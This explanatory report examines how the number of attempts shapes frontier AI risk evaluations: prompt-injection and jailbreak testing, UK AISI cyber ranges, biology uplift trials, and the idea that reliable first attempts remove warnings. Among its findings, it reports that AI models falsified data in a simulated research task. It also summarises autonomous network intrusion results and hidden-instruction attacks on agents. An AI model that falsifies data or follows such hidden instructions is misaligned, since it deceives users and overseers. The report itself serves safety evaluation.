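OpenAI also reports results from Gray Swan, a security company, on hidden instructions meant to divert an AI agent from its user's task. The estimated chance that at least one attack would succeed within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. If all scenarios were equally difficult, the success rates per attempt would be about 0.6% and 2.1%. A test with one attempt per scenario would then have made both models look very safe, with a difference of only 1.5 percentage points between them.

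A small attempt budget therefore understates risk in both kinds of test. It makes a model look less capable of causing harm in a capability test and harder to misuse in a safeguard test.

Tests of whether a model misbehaves on its own have the same problem. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

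An unsuccessful search is hard to interpret unless readers know its size. OpenAI gave four private companies extra access to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The companies found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The card does not say how many attempts they made or how many hours they spent, so readers cannot calculate how common such jailbreaks might still be. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks, which it then tried to block. One part of this testing used about 200,000 hours of AI chip time.

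In some ways these tests are harsher than real use. OpenAI tests the model's resistance to jailbreaks without the separate monitoring software that protects its public products. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly ask for dangerous help, so an attacker may not get all n attempts from one account. The company says it is less concerned about a single harmful biology answer because an attacker would probably need tailored help at many steps. But an attacker with several accounts could make more attempts, and OpenAI plans for threats such as fragmented requests and compromised accounts.

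### Why a result should reassure anyone

Critics complained in 2025 that developers published strong scores and then declared their models safe without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion. OpenAI, for example, said its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats but had not crossed that threshold. Its o3 model had matched or outscored experts on most of the company's biology tests, and OpenAI did not say what result would have changed its conclusion.

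The objection is weaker when a company concludes that its model is dangerous, as OpenAI did with Astra's hacking ability, because a mistake there leads to unnecessary safeguards. Reassuring conclusions need stronger evidence, and the 2026 cards contain several.

OpenAI concluded that Astra had not reached the Critical level in biology because it scored below the threshold on all four of the tests OpenAI now uses for that level. OpenAI calls three of these thresholds difficult to set and bases them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. In AI self-improvement, the card reports that Astra scored 78% on a set of real research bugs, which is below the threshold for the High level. The card does not state how many attempts the model had at each bug, which matters because a company using the model could run it again.

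Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. It reports that experts who worked with the model found that it had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made errors that only a knowledgeable user would catch. These weaknesses bear directly on whether it could replace such experts, and more attempts would not necessarily fix them, because someone would still have to recognise which answer was good.

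Anthropic's reasoning on hacking is less detailed. It places Mythos 5.1 in the lower of two risk tiers, partly because it has "yet to see novel offensive capability". The higher tier requires a model to conduct operations autonomously and to develop new offensive techniques, but its definition includes no success rate or attempt budget. In another test, Anthropic asked the model to find and exploit flaws in fully patched open-source software. The model achieved the top score on 17 of roughly 830 targets, or about 2%. That low rate would reassure the owner of one particular program, but it is much less reassuring if an attacker would be satisfied with any of the 830.

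Anthropic has a partial answer to such criticism. Where it already has the safeguards that a threshold requires, it may spend less time assessing whether the model has crossed that threshold. This makes sense for its threshold on known biological weapons, where it applies the safeguards anyway. It does not answer the criticism for the higher thresholds, where the company relies on the claim that the model has not reached them.

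The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that setting and evaluating thresholds for cyber risks "can be challenging". In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of potential harm from biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data. These difficulties explain why precise thresholds are rare, but not why a company would leave out the number of attempts, which it knows exactly.

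### What companies promise and what the law requires

Companies set out their thresholds and procedures in safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without solving open research problems.

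Stelling and colleagues scored the written commitments of twelve companies, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, and companies often promised only that they "may consider" an action. A company that tests carefully but commits to little in writing would therefore score badly.

Google DeepMind has since updated its *Frontier Safety Framework*, publishing version 3.1 in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the stricter security standard but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

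Two sets of rules now give these frameworks legal weight. The European Union's AI Act places legal obligations on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice. According to Stelling and colleagues, the code requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and to cover models that they use only internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a violation.

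Whether California can penalize a company for breaking its framework depends on what the company chose to write in it. If a framework promised at least ten attempts per task and a budget of 50 million tokens for each, an investigator could compare the promise with the test records. A company that promised only "appropriate" elicitation could run each task once and argue that it had complied. The penalty may discourage precise commitments, since promising a specific number of attempts creates a legal risk that a vaguer promise avoids.

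## Repeated runs of simulated network attacks

UK AISI runs each model several times on its cyber ranges, so the results show both whether a model can complete a whole simulated attack and how often. Two of these ranges, The Last Ones and Zero Energy, provide the clearest record so far of a dangerous ability progressing from no successes, to some, to success in every run.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. A model starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The route the designers built to that database has 32 steps, in nine groups according to McFadyen and colleagues. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Nobody defends the network, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens.

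No model had finished the range before April 2026, when UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched that figure. In July and August, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published further results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

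| Model | Results published | Average steps (of 32) | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | August 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Best US models | August 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

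If UK AISI had run Mythos Preview only once in April, it would have had about a 70% chance of recording a failure. A failure would have made the range seem as far beyond models' abilities as before.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. The 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65% for three successes in ten, and 26% to 88% for six in ten. If The Last Ones were the only evidence, the improvement between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints (versions of the model saved at different points in its development) could therefore be luck.

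Results on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, suggest that the improvement was real. The April version of Mythos Preview could not complete it, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The later checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs, which no model had done before. UK AISI concluded that large jumps can happen without a new model release. An evaluator who tests each model only once, before its launch, would have missed this jump.

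The developer may not have aimed for the jump, either. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, UK AISI thinks hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently.

### Partial progress as a warning

Until April 2026, counting only complete attacks would have produced nothing but zeros. The number of steps completed per run was more informative. The Decoder describes UK AISI charts on which older models such as GPT-4o soon stopped making progress however many tokens they used, while the newest kept advancing well past a million tokens. Opus 4.6, the best model just before Mythos Preview, got halfway through the attack on average. It had come out earlier the same year, so that result gave at most a few months' warning of a complete attack.

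The average number of steps a model completes can't be converted directly into its chance of finishing a run. Suppose all 32 steps were equally hard and any failure ended the run. A model that averaged 16 steps would then have about a 95% chance of passing each step and would finish about 22% of its runs, but Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten. The same calculation gives 46% for the April version of Mythos Preview, which finished 30% of its runs, and 80% for the best models in August, which finished 60% and 70%.

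Any one of these shortfalls could be due to chance, but it is less likely that all of them are. They probably occur because some later steps are much harder than the earlier ones, so many runs stall partway. The seven failed runs of Mythos Preview ended after about 18 steps on average.

This makes the date of the first complete attack hard to predict. If one missing skill stops a model at step 18, a successor with that skill may reach step 32. Overseers who tracked the average could have known that models were getting closer to finishing, but not that the next one would finish.

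### One success in ten

Of the models in the table, occasional success matters most for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released it on July 16, 2026 and planned to make it freely downloadable by July 27, after which no company could limit how often someone runs it. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests.

UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 is well below the best US models, and the average number of steps completed supports this. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest downloadable model at hacking. The number of complete attacks is a weaker basis for comparison, because if Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, it could easily have failed all ten runs and scored zero, as Opus 4.6 did.

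That one success matters to an attacker who can retry, because runs are cheap. The Decoder gives UK AISI's costs for a run of 100 million tokens as about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. At GLM-5.2's price, a model that finished one run in ten would cost about $460 per complete attack. At DeepSeek's price, $460 would pay for more than 380 runs, and even a model that finished only 1% of them would almost certainly succeed at least once. These calculations assume that the network resets after every failure, which happens in a simulation but not at a real company.

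Kimi K3 also shows that failure on one test can be a poor guide to failure on another. It never gained full control on any of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, whereas the strongest models did so on 20 on average. Yet it carried out a whole network attack once, which an overseer relying on the ExploitBench result might have thought it could not do. The planted route in The Last Ones may not require the skill that ExploitBench measures.

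### Zero Energy

In April, UK AISI had already warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to tell the strongest models apart. It spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, and its machines have automated protection.

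The most important difference from The Last Ones is that the designers planted no attack route. They tried to secure the network and did not know whether a way in existed. The model received only a goal and administrative control of the research section, with no passwords or internet access.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which UK AISI published on December 1, 2026, reports tests of three OpenAI models with their safeguards against hacking switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every run. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes the remark and dates the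 GPT-6.2 Astra tests to November 10–13, before the model's release.

The two successful models differed in speed and cost. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives these medians from UK AISI's technical report:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

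The newer model was almost three times as fast and cost about 60% less. Neither model failed, so a pass-or-fail score would show no difference between them.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The time made headlines, sometimes beside the five months people had spent building the range. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, this compares the time needed to build a test with the time needed to pass it. UK AISI's estimate of 20 expert hours is for The Last Ones, so it can't be compared with the Zero Energy time either.

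### From no run to every run

UK AISI's result of 12 successes in a row supports a true success rate above about 78%, with 95% confidence, but doesn't prove that the model always succeeds. A model with a 78% success rate would succeed in all 12 runs about 5% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). For GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes, the lower limit is about 76%, or about 66% if the interrupted run is counted as a failure.

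At a 78% success rate, the chance of breaking into ten such networks without a failure is about 8%. To show that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds at least 95% of the time, UK AISI would need 59 successes in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to this network, because other networks may have no way in that the model can find.

Still, the results differ from those on The Last Ones, where for months models succeeded in some runs and failed in others, so the verdict depended on how many runs the evaluators made. On Zero Energy, one run per model would have given the same verdict as a dozen, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run and both Astra models succeeded in every run. Evaluators saw no model that succeeded only some of the time, and pass@1 and pass@k rose together.

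If dangerous abilities usually arrived this way, overseers would get no advance notice from extra attempts. One model would fail a test that allowed a hundred runs and the next model would pass it, just as they would with a single run.

### Whether the jump was as sudden as it looks

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't rule out occasional success. If it had twelve runs, like GPT-6.2 Astra, and failed them all, its true success rate could still be as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once about 92% of the time. UK AISI also notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Sol was clearly much worse than the Astra models under these conditions, but the period in which models succeed occasionally may have begun with Sol without showing up in the results.

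Three models from one developer are also a very small sample. UK AISI first used Zero Energy when models that could solve it already existed, so it did not see earlier models improve on it. A model with ability between Sol's and Astra's might succeed in three runs out of ten. UK AISI plans to test other developers' models, which could show such intermediate success rates. Intermediate checkpoints could also show them, since Mythos Preview's results changed so much from one checkpoint to another.

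Partial progress is harder to measure on Zero Energy than on The Last Ones. The Last Ones has a planted route with steps that evaluators can count, so a failed run can still score 16 out of 32. Zero Energy has no planted route, which makes it more realistic but leaves evaluators without an agreed list of steps, and two models may take different paths to the same goal. Evaluators can record when a model takes over a machine or a section of the network, but they can't easily judge how much work remains, so Zero Energy is less useful for early warning.

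An error in the range's network settings also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into outer machines, as intended. UK AISI describes the actual starting point as one of assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The error may explain why the Astra models never failed, but it doesn't explain why Sol did, because Sol had the same advantage. Suppose that getting in from outside would have worked in 40% of runs, and everything after that in all of them. The full attack would then have succeeded only 40% of the time. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

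Active defenders could have had a similar effect. Zero Energy's automated protection was running, but no person or AI system investigated or responded to alerts. A security team that caught half of the attacks would have cut a perfect success rate to 50%. UK AISI had also switched off one Windows protection that didn't work inside the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. The effect of the network's small size is less certain. It has no cloud services or real users, so it offers fewer ways in than most companies' networks, but it also gives a model less to explore.

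These weaknesses cast more doubt on what the result shows about real companies than on the difference between the models. UK AISI tested the models without safeguards, so the results don't describe the versions OpenAI offers to the public. UK AISI also calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved them.

Easier tests had given earlier warnings. UK AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time a year later. By August 2026, four closed models had completed The Last Ones. In tests by Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on short simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws. Comparing those averages with its much lower score on Irregular's long attack scenarios would have shown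 that Sol had most of the separate skills but often failed to combine them.

OpenAI had a more direct warning, because by August it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity for Astra. It had rated Sol only High. UK AISI considers that its Zero Energy results support the Critical rating that both Astra models later received. In particular, the models devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

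The period of occasional success therefore came several months earlier, on an easier range. When Mythos Preview was completing The Last Ones in three runs out of ten, it would probably have failed every run on a range like Zero Energy. An overseer who looked at both ranges could have treated occasional success on the easier one as a sign that models would complete the harder one next.

It is less clear how useful that sign would have been. UK AISI had seen most of this evidence and run many of the tests itself, yet it expected Zero Energy to last much longer than it did. It has repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026. The earlier results were much better evidence of the direction of progress than of its timing. The timing mattered here because UK AISI needed five months to build the harder test, and OpenAI needed less than that to go from a model that always failed it to one that never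 failed.

### Hours of trial and error inside one run

Every run on Zero Energy started fresh, so each of the 23 successful runs counts as a first-attempt success, though none was quick or flawless. According to UK AISI's technical report, which Zorz quotes, the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them", combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens.

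A model that works by trial and error will usually make some failed attempts within a run, and the success rate per run does not reflect them. On a live network, defenders monitoring the network might find traces of those failures.

Defenders also have less time to notice an attack. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted almost two days, long enough for a company's security staff to work a day, go home and return. If started at 6 p.m., GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would end by 9:30 the next morning, and its fastest would end before midnight.

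## Laboratory biology, where people learn by failing

A model attacking a simulated network can test an idea, see that it was wrong and try another within seconds. In a biology laboratory the same cycle may take days, partly because cells need time to grow before anyone can tell whether they are healthy. Each failure also uses up materials that somebody has to buy or make again. A computer can test a program by running it, but someone has to carry out a laboratory procedure to be sure it works.

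Correct procedures can fail too. *LabVLA* (2026), a study of laboratory robots, lists problems that tidy benchmarks leave out, including drifting equipment, variable reagents, contamination and unexpected failures. People cope with these partly through tacit knowledge, skill that is hard to write down.

Some of that skill is quick to learn. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques, such as measuring small volumes, in days with supervision or weeks alone. They put learning to run a whole procedure in the right order at weeks to months, learning to adapt one to local conditions at months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented at years. They argue that lack of laboratory experience is a weak protection against misuse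 because the easiest routes to harm need only the basic skills.

### A trial with 153 beginners

The best evidence on how much AI helps beginners with laboratory work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Earlier hands-on studies had been short or had involved ten people or fewer.

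Participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no procedure and no help from staff. Three of the five tasks were the core steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference in points (95% interval) | Median attempts to succeed, without and with AI |
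|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 8 and 5 |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 4 and 3 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 2 and 2 |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 2 and 2 |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 2 and 2 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | – |

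Only nine people completed all three core tasks, five without AI and four with it. The clearest benefit was in cell culture, where people with AI finished about six days earlier on average and typically needed three attempts instead of four. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without.

The median of two attempts on the harder tasks is misleading because it leaves out the people who never succeeded, who were the majority. Participants could make unlimited attempts, but each took so long that they had time for only a few in eight weeks. At least half of those who succeeded at cloning needed two or more attempts, so no more than about 9% of either group can have succeeded on the first. People also remembered their mistakes, so the pass@k formula does not apply to them, because it assumes independent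 attempts such as a model's fresh runs.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. When they pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

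Whether that is reassuring depends on how large an effect would be worrying. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing the smallest effect that matters for safety before a trial starts and recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. Its example of such an effect is a fivefold increase in what people can do. The Active Site results make an average gain of that size very unlikely for mid-2025 models, but are compatible with a doubling.

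As on the cyber ranges, partial progress was more informative than completion. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached each one except the last step of cloning.

### Planning errors and bench errors

In the original analysis, cloning also seemed to give the clearest evidence that beginners lacked hands-on skill. Participants had to choose the right materials from a supplied stock, choose a method, and do the bench work. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials and 56 appeared to have requested the right ones, but only 12 succeeded.

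Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), reached a different explanation by reading the laboratory notebooks and AI conversations. Many of the 56 had requested the right materials along with others, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 33 people used the right materials, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. The other 31 could not have succeeded however well they carried out the physical steps.

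Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41% (95% interval roughly 26% to 59%). If all 60 people who requested materials had had a workable plan and had done equally well at the bench, about 25 would have succeeded, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the people who planned badly may also have been worse at the bench. Still, better advice alone might have prevented many of the failures.

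Rodriguez and colleagues, of SecureBio and RAND, report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The mid-2025 models were also much worse at handling badly written questions. A new trial might therefore find a larger effect. It would also show how much of the remaining failure comes from bench work, where better text may help less. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because technique is easier to copy from a video than from a description.

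### Help with plans and with troubleshooting

AI helps beginners far more when the task is written. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes an experiment in which non-experts wrote laboratory procedures for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible procedure were 4.7 times as high for those using AI as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). UK AISI scored the procedures against a ten-point rubric and had some of them carried out in a laboratory to validate the scores.

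The 4.7 figure compares odds, not probabilities, but Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that people were almost five times more likely to succeed. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible procedure, odds 4.7 times as high would correspond to about 34%, or 3.4 times as many people. If 40% had done so, they would correspond to about 76%, or less than twice as many.

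Transformer also reports that, in UK AISI's internal studies, beginners who could consult a language model managed some difficult laboratory work. Without a comparison group, this does not show that they succeeded because of the model. In the Active Site trial, more than half of the people without AI succeeded at cell culture, which the organisers had expected to be hard.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested beginners on eight sets of written and computer-based tasks. Ten participants had no scientific background, and 47 had a scientific background and could program. With AI, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone, but they did worse than the models working alone. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares this result with the Active Site trial and concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than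 with physical work.

In a small trial that Anthropic reported in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs who had the model also wrote better plans for a catastrophic biological scenario than those with only the internet. Their average scores were 0.64 and 0.37 out of 1, respectively. No plan was fully viable, and nobody tried to carry one out.

Troubleshooting falls between planning and bench work, because the adviser has to interpret what has already gone wrong. UK AISI found that the best models were up to 90% better than human experts at giving troubleshooting advice, and GPT-6 Astra later exceeded the expert threshold on OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench. But a written question usually contains the facts needed to answer it, while a beginner whose cells are dying may not notice the detail that explains why. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab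 science* (November 2026) introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data, partly because real laboratory work produces ambiguous images and conflicting observations that published figures often lack.

Choosing what to do next is harder for models than explaining what happened. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real projects up to a point where the laboratory had made a decision, and asked for the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Each agent had one run per task, so the scores don't measure how much a second run would have added. One-sentence hints showed that the models often had the necessary knowledge, which suggests that an experienced user would get more out of them than a beginner would.

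### Antibodies that bind in the first round

Drug discovery is a harmless example of AI reducing the number of experimental rounds. Many modern medicines are antibodies, which are proteins that attach to a specific target. Researchers traditionally find them by immunising animals or by screening collections of variants, often billions, through repeated rounds of selection. Designing an antibody on a computer used to work so rarely that it was seldom a practical alternative.

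In 2025 the company Chai Discovery reported that its model Chai-2 had designed antibodies for 52 targets, with at most 20 designs per target. About 16% of the designs bound to their target, more than a hundred times the rate for earlier computational methods. For half of the targets, at least one design worked in the first round of laboratory tests, and the process took less than two weeks.

The "first round" here includes many attempts at each target, because each design is a separate attempt and the laboratory tests them all together. The 50% figure is therefore close to pass@20, and the 16% figure is close to pass@1. If every design had had a 16% chance of binding, 20 designs per target would have produced at least one binder for about 97% of the targets. The actual figure was 50%, so some targets were much harder than others, as some programming problems are for language models.

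Most of the designs still failed, but they failed at the same time on one laboratory plate instead of one after another over months. At a success rate a hundred times lower, 20 designs would produce at least one binder only about 3% of the time, and researchers would need hundreds of designs for a 50% chance of finding one. Binding is also only the first requirement for a medicine, which must then pass much slower tests of safety and effectiveness.

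This parallel approach works where a laboratory can make many candidates cheaply and measure them all quickly. It helps little with a long procedure in which one person has to perform every step correctly, which is closer to what participants in the Active Site trial faced.

### Laboratories run by AI

Other AI-run laboratory work still improves by repeated experiment. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* cites a project in which OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells. According to OpenAI, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds and reduced the cost by 40%. The model used the results of each round to choose the next experiments, and few human teams could match this scale of trial and error.

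*LabApprentice* (2026) describes a laboratory robot that learns between runs. Each run starts with a fresh AI session, but the agent first reads programs and skills saved from earlier runs, which are meant to make later runs shorter. Such runs are not independent attempts as model evaluations define them, because the chance of success can rise from one to the next. A pass@k calculated from the first few runs would therefore understate what the robot can do after fifty.

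Small errors also accumulate when robots do physical work. In *BioAgent*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a two-armed robot on two laboratory tasks. It completed 66% of 50 runs on a 20-step task and 58% of 50 runs on a 31-step task, and it could recover from some errors by itself. If the steps were independent and equally hard, both results would correspond to about 98% success per step. People had reviewed each procedure's requirements in advance and taught the robot skills it lacked, so these figures do not show how well a robot would work out an unfamiliar procedure alone.

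Automated laboratories still depend on people when something breaks. The title of Sisson's (2026) article, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes this arrangement. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* covers a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

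### Whether written tests overstate ability at the bench

Sceptics can point to two contrasting results from 2025. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, as METR (2026) recounts. A few months later, people with access to o3 and similar models were no more likely than others to complete the core laboratory tasks. Forecasters had expected AI to raise the completion rate from 12% to 27%. If a developer treats high scores on written tests as evidence that beginners can do dangerous work, it may impose restrictions that hamper useful science for little gain in safety.

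The objection is largely right for the models of mid-2025, but the notebooks suggest a different reason from the one sceptics usually give. In cloning, the models often gave the wrong answer on a part of the task that needed no bench skill, whereas sceptics tend to say that the models knew the answer and the beginners lacked the skill to use it. The written tests had overstated how well the models would plan for a beginner, because specialists had written the questions clearly and included the relevant facts. Beginners left facts out and could not recognise a bad reply.

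That kind of gap can close even if people's manual skill stays the same. Models that ask for missing information, or that cope better with vague questions, would bring beginners' results closer to the test scores. People will also get more practice at using AI. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although many laboratory problems are visible. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case, partly because they did not test models combined with specialised tools or laboratory automation.

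Trials can also err in the other direction. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and split the workflow into separate tasks, so participants never had to set up a laboratory or carry a project through from start to finish. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by one of the trial's organisers, says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects, and recommends running new ones about every six months. A repeat could change opinions considerably. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial showed a fivefold benefit.

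Written scores are therefore reasonable evidence of the advice a well-informed user could get, but they are a poor guide to how often a beginner will succeed. A developer that waits for a bench trial before adding safeguards will get results for the previous year's models. The Active Site trial, for example, ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026.

### The traces that failures leave

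Limited evidence suggests that AI reduces the number of failures at the bench. In the one large trial, the clearest effect was that participants with AI needed one fewer attempt on one task. The reanalysis gives some reason to expect a larger reduction with current models, mainly through fewer planning errors. No trial found that beginners reliably succeeded at a complex procedure on the first try.

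Failures in a laboratory leave traces that outsiders could in principle observe. Someone who fails needs replacement materials, and the supplier has a record of each order. Failures also make a project take longer, which gives colleagues, landlords or investigators more time to notice it. Every additional session with hazardous material adds to the risk of an accident, and accidents have happened in both legitimate research and past weapons programmes.

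Planning help and bench skill would reduce these traces in different ways. If a model corrects a bad plan before anyone places an order, it prevents the failed attempt, along with its orders and accidents. The 31 participants who used the wrong materials or method would have been easier to spot from their purchases than people who planned correctly. Better bench technique also reduces repeat orders, but only once work has started. Testing many candidates at once, as in antibody design, mostly saves time. It can reduce the number of separate orders while increasing the size of an order.

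Fewer failures per project need not mean fewer accidents overall. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that AI may increase the total risk by bringing more people into advanced biology, including hobbyists and poorly equipped laboratories that work outside normal safety rules. If each person needed three attempts instead of four, a third more people would make the same total number of attempts. An investigator looking for one malicious project would then have fewer of its failures to find, among just as many from everyone else.

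## The argument that reliable first attempts remove warnings

People who attempt something difficult and dangerous, in a laboratory or elsewhere, usually fail at first, and their failures give others a chance to stop them. If AI makes success likely at the first attempt, that chance may disappear. The argument runs as follows:

1. Overseers learn of many dangers from failed attempts.
2. An actor who rarely succeeds will usually fail several times before succeeding, so overseers have something to notice.
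3. An actor who nearly always succeeds will usually have no failures before the first success.
4. Therefore, the more reliable AI systems become at a dangerous task, the more likely it is that the first event overseers see is the harm itself.

The actor can be a person using an AI model or an AI system acting on its own. Premises 2 and 3 are mostly arithmetic. An actor with a 5% success rate fails 19 times on average before the first success, while one with a 90% success rate fails about 0.11 times. Premise 1 is an empirical claim that only the record of real incidents can test. The conclusion also needs an unstated premise, that only a failure would expose the actor.

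### If overseers can notice only failures

A small model shows how much depends on these premises. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. An actor tries a task repeatedly and succeeds each time with probability p. Overseers notice each failed attempt with probability d, and when they notice one, they stop the actor. Each attempt therefore succeeds (probability p), fails and alerts the overseers (probability (1 − p)d), or fails without alerting them, in which case the actor tries again. The chance of succeeding before anyone notices is

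p / (p + (1 − p)d)

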